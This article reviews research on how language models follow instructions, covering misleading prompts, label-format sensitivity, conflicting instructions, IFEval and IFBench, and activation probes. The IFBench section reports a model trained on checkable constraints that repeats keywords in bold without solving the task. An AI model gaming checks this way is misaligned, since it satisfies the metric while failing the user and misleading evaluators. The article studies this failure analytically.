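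Early models failed in much more basic ways. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave written instructions to GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. When asked for a particular word of a sentence, such as the fourth, it succeeded only 2% of the time. On longer tasks, it often continued the text or wrote more instructions, as base models tend to do, so the result is weak evidence of whether it understood the request.

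### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

Instruction-tuned models made a better test possible. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, used textual inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If a passage calls Milan the home of the La Scala opera house, for example, it follows that La Scala is in Milan. Kung and Peng later removed most of the task description from their prompts, but Webson and Pavlick also replaced it with a wrong one. They wrote more than 30 templates of several kinds:

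| Kind of template | Example of the text added to the two sentences |
|---|---|
| Proper instruction | "Are we justified in saying that…?" |
| Misleading, related task | "Can that be paraphrased as…?" |
| Misleading, unrelated task | "Is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock |
| Empty | Nothing |

They trained several models on 4 to 256 labelled examples in each template, and gave GPT-3 16 examples in its prompt. In every model, irrelevant text worked about as well as a proper instruction. Results with misleading templates varied between models, but empty templates generally did much worse.

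The words the models had to answer with mattered more than the instruction. With 32 examples, one model's median accuracy was 22.2 percentage points lower when "yes" and "no" were swapped, so that "yes" meant the sentence didn't follow. The instruction-tuned T0 learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog".

However, labelled examples reveal the task whatever the prompt says, so the results without examples are more informative. Without examples, only the T0 models did much better than chance. T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, performed differently on average across the kinds of template. But it scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the second sentence was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the prompt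 would always have answered yes and scored only 52.7%.

Webson and Pavlick considered whether the models simply ignore their prompts, but rejected this as a full explanation because the kind of template made a consistent difference in some comparisons. They concluded that the models don't use instructions the way people do. They hadn't tested any people, but they found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% when the only prompt was a complaint about Middle English grammar.

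### People on the same prompts

Two years later, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) did test people, in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* They recruited participants online and gave each a single test item, so that nobody could work out the task from earlier items. They also fixed a weakness in the original design by choosing sentences for the misleading prompts so that the right answer to the stated question was always the wrong answer to the inference question.

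One passage, for instance, says that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe. The prompt asks whether the next sentence, "A female rabbit is called a buck", has lots of words in common with the passage. The correct answer is yes, even though the sentence doesn't follow from the passage. A person's answer therefore shows whether they compared the words, as the prompt asked, or judged whether the sentence follows.

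The table shows how often people and models gave the right answer to the inference question under two of the prompts:

| | Complaint about Middle English | "Does that have the same meaning as…?" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79% | 0% |
| T0++ | 83% | 100% |
| Flan-T5 | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 100% |

People did very well with the irrelevant prompt, apparently because inference seemed the obvious task when they saw two sentences and a yes-or-no choice. So a model's good performance with irrelevant prompts isn't evidence that it processes instructions differently from a person. With misleading prompts, people did what the prompt asked, while most of the models tended to do inference anyway.

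GPT-4 was the exception. It behaved more like the human participants overall on the misleading prompts, though its results varied a lot and the prompt in the table is one of its failures. Scores for single prompts are rough because each misleading prompt had only five items, so 60% means three out of five.

A small pilot study with students suggests that labelled examples can override an instruction for people too. The researchers told participants whether each answer was correct for the inference task, whatever their instruction said. Those with the paraphrasing instruction quickly switched to inference. One student told to judge grammar eventually worked out the real task, while another stayed confused. So a model that learns inference from labelled examples despite a misleading prompt may be doing what a person would do. The results without examples are harder to explain this way, and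 they show that T0++ and Flan-T5 failed to respond to a change in the instruction's meaning.

### Changing only the labels

A model should also be unaffected by changes that don't matter. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 instruction-tuned models the multiple-choice questions from MMLU with three kinds of option label: letters, numbers or Roman numerals. The instruction changed to match. With letters, for example, it told the model to pick the correct option and respond with only the letter. The questions and options were otherwise identical:

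| Model | A/B/C/D | 1/2/3/4 | I/II/III/IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 models | 42.2% | 63.1% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.9% | 79.6% | 78.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.1% | 72.3% | 71.6% |
| Llama 8B | 29.1% | 65.4% | 2.9% |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.0% | 63.6% | 0.0% |

The average drop of 30 points between numbers and Roman numerals isn't a loss of knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%, so a model can only get 0% by giving answers that the scoring rejects. Lim and Lim counted an answer as correct only if it matched the label exactly, so a reply such as "B. Kidney" would score zero even if B was right.

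A simple calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose Llama 8B knew the answers equally well in all three conditions, and that with numbers it always replied in the required form. Its score of 2.9% with Roman numerals would then mean that only about 4% of its replies were a bare numeral:

$$\frac{2.9}{65.4} \approx 0.04$$

Adding the text of the option breaks the instruction to respond with only the label, but it is a different mistake from choosing the wrong option, and a single accuracy score combines the two. Accuracy also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. Two of the 32-billion-parameter models were almost unaffected by the choice of labels, while a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 80.6% with numbers and 8.4% with Roman numerals, but this was on a small sample of the questions. Lim and Lim also compressed all the models to 4-bit weights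 to save memory, which may have made some of them less reliable.

A second experiment is better evidence that some models use the instruction. When Lim and Lim removed it and left only the question and options, OLMo 2 32B lost 36 points with letters and 34 with Roman numerals, but less than one point with numbers. Qwen 32B lost 6, 26 and 2 points respectively. Since only the instruction had changed, these models must have relied on it to choose the form of their answers. Removing it made little difference for some of the models that were already failing.

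In a third experiment, Lim and Lim kept the instruction and labels but deleted the text of the options, so the model had to choose between four blanks. A model that picked a label anyway would score about 25%. The average score was 23% with numbers, 14% with letters and 13% with Roman numerals. Lim and Lim take this as proof that models can't carry out simple directives. But a person might reasonably reply that the options are missing, and the scoring would count that as a failure. Without seeing the replies, we can't tell whether a low-scoring model missed the instruction or noticed that the options were missing.

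### Instructions that conflict with a familiar task

Misleading prompts are ambiguous because a participant might suspect that the experimenter made a mistake. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, avoided this ambiguity by openly asking for an unusual answer. They asked tuned Qwen3.5 models of five sizes each question twice, once with an ordinary instruction and once with a conflicting one. The conflicting instruction was to choose an incorrect option on a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem.

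If a model doesn't know the answer, giving a wrong one isn't evidence that it followed the instruction. Their measure therefore counts only the questions that a model answers correctly in the ordinary condition. If $y$ is the correct answer, $\hat{y}^{s}$ the model's answer to the ordinary instruction and $\hat{y}^{c}$ its answer to the conflicting one, the failure rate is

$$P(\hat{y}^{c} = y \mid \hat{y}^{s} = y)$$

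A rate of 100% means that the model always gives the ordinary answer, whatever the instruction says. The table shows averages over three wordings of each instruction:

| Model size | Accuracy, reading questions | Failure rate, reading questions | Failure rate, film reviews | Failure rate, arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.2% | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2B | 81.1% | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
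| 4B | 90.6% | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9B | 92.8% | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27B | 95.0% | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The instruction made almost no difference to the smallest model, which chose the correct option on 70.2% of the reading questions when asked for the correct one and on 69.0% when asked for an incorrect one. The 27B model nearly always complied, and it failed on only 0.5% of a set of school science questions. Whether this kind of model follows the instruction can therefore depend on its size.

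The results in the middle of the table are harder to interpret. The 9B model's rate on the reading questions matches the 25% expected from picking one of four options at random. The model may have followed the instruction on three quarters of the questions and ignored it on the rest, or it may often have stopped giving its usual answer without specifically avoiding the correct one. Only rates well below 25% are clear evidence that a model uses the instruction to rule out the correct option. With two sentiment labels, the rate would have to be well below 50%.

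The wording also had a large effect at the intermediate sizes. On sentences from financial news, the 9B model's average failure rate was 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points over the three wordings. With that average and spread, the model must have followed one wording more than 90% of the time and another less than 20% of the time, although both gave the same instruction to answer with the opposite sentiment. The model clearly fails the standard that rewording shouldn't matter, and testing a single wording would have hidden this.

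Results for arithmetic are less regular. On MultiArith, the failure rate rose from 5% in the 9B model to 18% in the 27B model, but the dataset has only 180 problems, so the difference is about 24. The rates for the two smallest models are even less informative, because those models solved fewer than 9% of the problems in the ordinary condition.

Farajidizaji and Raina also made the conflicting task harder by switching off the models' option to reason before answering and, on multiple-choice and sentiment questions, comparing only the scores of the permitted labels at the first token. To give the opposite sentiment, a model therefore has to work out the real sentiment and reverse it in a single pass through its layers. A small model might use the instruction correctly if it could write down the real sentiment first. But a model that only made mistakes in combining the two steps should give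 a more random mixture of answers. The 0.8B model failed more than 90% of the time on all three sentiment datasets, which looks more like a strong preference for the ordinary answer.

### Constraints that a program can check

The tests so far use instructions that researchers designed to expose failures. Developers more often report scores on IFEval, the benchmark whose prompts revealed differences in Gemma's later-layer activations. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes it as about 540 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as a required length, format or use of capitals. A short program checks whether each answer meets its constraints, so no human or model has to judge it.

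A test can score a model by the share of individual constraints its answers satisfy or by the share of prompts on which its answer satisfies every constraint. The two scores can differ considerably. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and failures are independent, it meets all the constraints in a three-constraint prompt only about 73% of the time ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$).

By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored over 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models on the 25 types of constraint in IFEval. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires every $n$th word to be in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models at the time, scored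 below 50%.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the IFEval constraints. The drop alone doesn't prove this, because they chose the new constraints to be challenging. Counting every $n$th word is harder than avoiding capital letters, even for a model that has practised neither.

They ran a cleaner comparison that kept the type of constraint the same. For example, they trained a model to stay within limits of 20 to 40 sentences, then tested it with limits of 1 to 20. It consistently did worse than models whose training included the tested range. If the model had simply learned to read the number and stay below it, the range should have mattered less. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked about as well as training on exactly the tested range, and often better.

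They also tried to improve the models through reinforcement learning, with a reward for every constraint that an answer satisfied. The training used the IFEval types and 29 new ones, but none from IFBench. The table compares the result with earlier stages of Tulu 3 8B, the Llama descendant from Zhou's layer exchanges:

| Version of Tulu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
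| After supervised instruction tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

The IFBench score rose by 19 points, although the model had not trained on any of the benchmark's constraints. So it learned something that transfers to new kinds of instruction, at least among instructions a program can check. Some of the transfer probably comes from shared skills, since the researchers designed the training constraints to teach counting, copying and formatting. In a separate comparison on one set of training prompts, reinforcement learning raised the IFEval score to 89.7 but the IFBench score only to 30.6, so a large gain on familiar constraints doesn't guarantee a large gain on new ones.

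The quality of the answers fell after this training. The AlpacaEval 2 score, which depends on a judge's preferences, dropped by 12 points. In one example, the prompt asked for the price reduction that would maximise a flower shop's profit, and required certain keywords and highlighted sections. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem. When GPT-4.1 judged how well the answers dealt with each prompt without its constraints, it generally preferred the model from before this training.

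A model that repeats the keywords responds to the meaning of part of the instruction but ignores the question that came with it. A model can therefore score well on checkable constraints with a poor grasp of what the user wanted. Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this by raising the reward when a separate model of human preferences rated an answer highly and lowering it otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30, only 4.5 points above where it had started. That run lasted 1,100 steps, so longer training might have balanced the two better.

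A model doesn't need instruction tuning to learn this skill. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained directly on the constraints, scored 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench, handling new constraints better than Tulu did. Its starting point may not explain the difference, because its template also encouraged it to reason before answering and it could write much longer outputs. A version of Qwen2.5 7B trained the same way learned to satisfy constraints without becoming a useful assistant, scoring 53.7 on IFBench but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2.

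### An internal direction that predicts compliance

A model's activations before it writes an answer might show whether it is likely to follow an instruction. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) used constraints from IFEval and trained linear probes to look for a direction in the activations that separates prompts the model will comply with from those it won't.

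They measured the probe's performance with AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The probe scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on tasks it had not seen, but close to chance on types of instruction it had not seen. Early layers worked slightly better than later ones, so information related to compliance is available well before the layers nearest the output.

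The failure to transfer suggests that there is no single internal signal for "this answer will comply". It also suggests a less interesting explanation for the success on new tasks. Suppose a model satisfies a keyword constraint 90% of the time and a ban on commas 30% of the time, and that both are equally common. A probe that only recognised which constraint the prompt contained would have an AUROC of

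$$0.75 \times 0.875 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.75 \times 0.125 + 0.25 \times 0.875) \approx 0.81$$

because 75% of the successes involve keywords and 87.5% of the failures involve commas. A probe trained on both constraints would do well on any new task with one of them, and no better than chance on a new type of constraint. It would know nothing about whether a particular answer was going to succeed.

But recognising the type of constraint can't be the whole explanation, because the direction Heo and colleagues found also has some influence on behaviour. When they moved the activations along it, the models complied more often than after random changes, and the quality of the answers didn't fall. They also found that the direction was related more closely to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction. This matches the 9B Qwen model's extreme sensitivity to wording,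 though neither result shows that both involve the same mechanism.

### Missing understanding, strong habits or unfair tests

A model can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. If a small Qwen model is asked for an incorrect option and chooses the correct one, it may not have interpreted the instruction correctly. Or it may have, but its tendency to choose correct options was too strong for the instruction to override. The test may also have required something else the model couldn't do, such as two steps of work in one pass.

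Unfair testing is a good explanation for some of the most dramatic results, including the low scores on questions with blank options and, at least in part, the scores of zero under exact matching. It also explains why models succeeded with irrelevant prompts, since people did too. It is less convincing for the results with conflicting instructions. The 27B model followed those instructions almost perfectly under the same conditions, so their wording can't have been hopelessly unclear.

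Some of the evidence points to habit. On all three sets of multiple-choice questions, the 2B model failed more often than the 0.8B model, although its ordinary accuracy was higher. For both models, the failure rate was also highest on the dataset with the highest ordinary accuracy. This is what one would expect if practice at a task makes a model more likely to give the usual answer before it becomes able to suppress that answer. But lucky guesses could produce a similar pattern. The 0.8B model answered 57% of one set of science questions correctly, and if it guessed whenever it didn't know, about a quarter of those correct answers were luck. A lucky answer is more likely to change when the prompt does, which lowers the failure rate of weaker models.

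*Find the Intention of Instruction* (2024) tests whether models can identify which of several candidate instructions fits a given text, and reports that tuned models often carry out one of the candidates instead. A model that obeys a candidate must have used some of its meaning, so this failure is more direct evidence of habit. The model has learned to obey instructions so readily that it has trouble comparing them. The paper takes the results as a sign that models lack a robust understanding of what instructions require, so the same behaviour can support either reading.

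There may also be no sharp line between failing to understand an instruction and failing to act on it. In Laubrock's experiments on negated statements, the base models' activations contained the correct answer, but the models gave the wrong one. If a small Qwen model represents the word "incorrectly" but that representation doesn't affect its choice, which kind of failure this is depends partly on how the terms are defined. Finding the word with a probe wouldn't settle the question, since any model can carry a trace of a word in its prompt.

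Farajidizaji and Raina say that their measures show when models fail but not why. One way to find out would be to extend their set-up by showing the model an instruction and two finished answers, then asking which answer follows the instruction. Half of the trials would use the ordinary instruction to answer correctly, so that always choosing the correct answer would score 50%. If a model did well on this test but still couldn't produce an incorrect answer when instructed to, it would have the information it needed, and habit would be the better explanation for its failure.

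Another test could use material with no usual answer. A prompt could state that one of four invented words is marked and ask for a word that isn't. If a model answered correctly but failed on science questions with an equally simple instruction, the familiar task would be the likely cause. If it failed on both, even with several wordings and room to write down the marked word first, that would be much better evidence that it doesn't use what the instruction says. If writing down the intermediate step also fixed the failures on the science questions, the original test had measured how much the model could do in a single pass.
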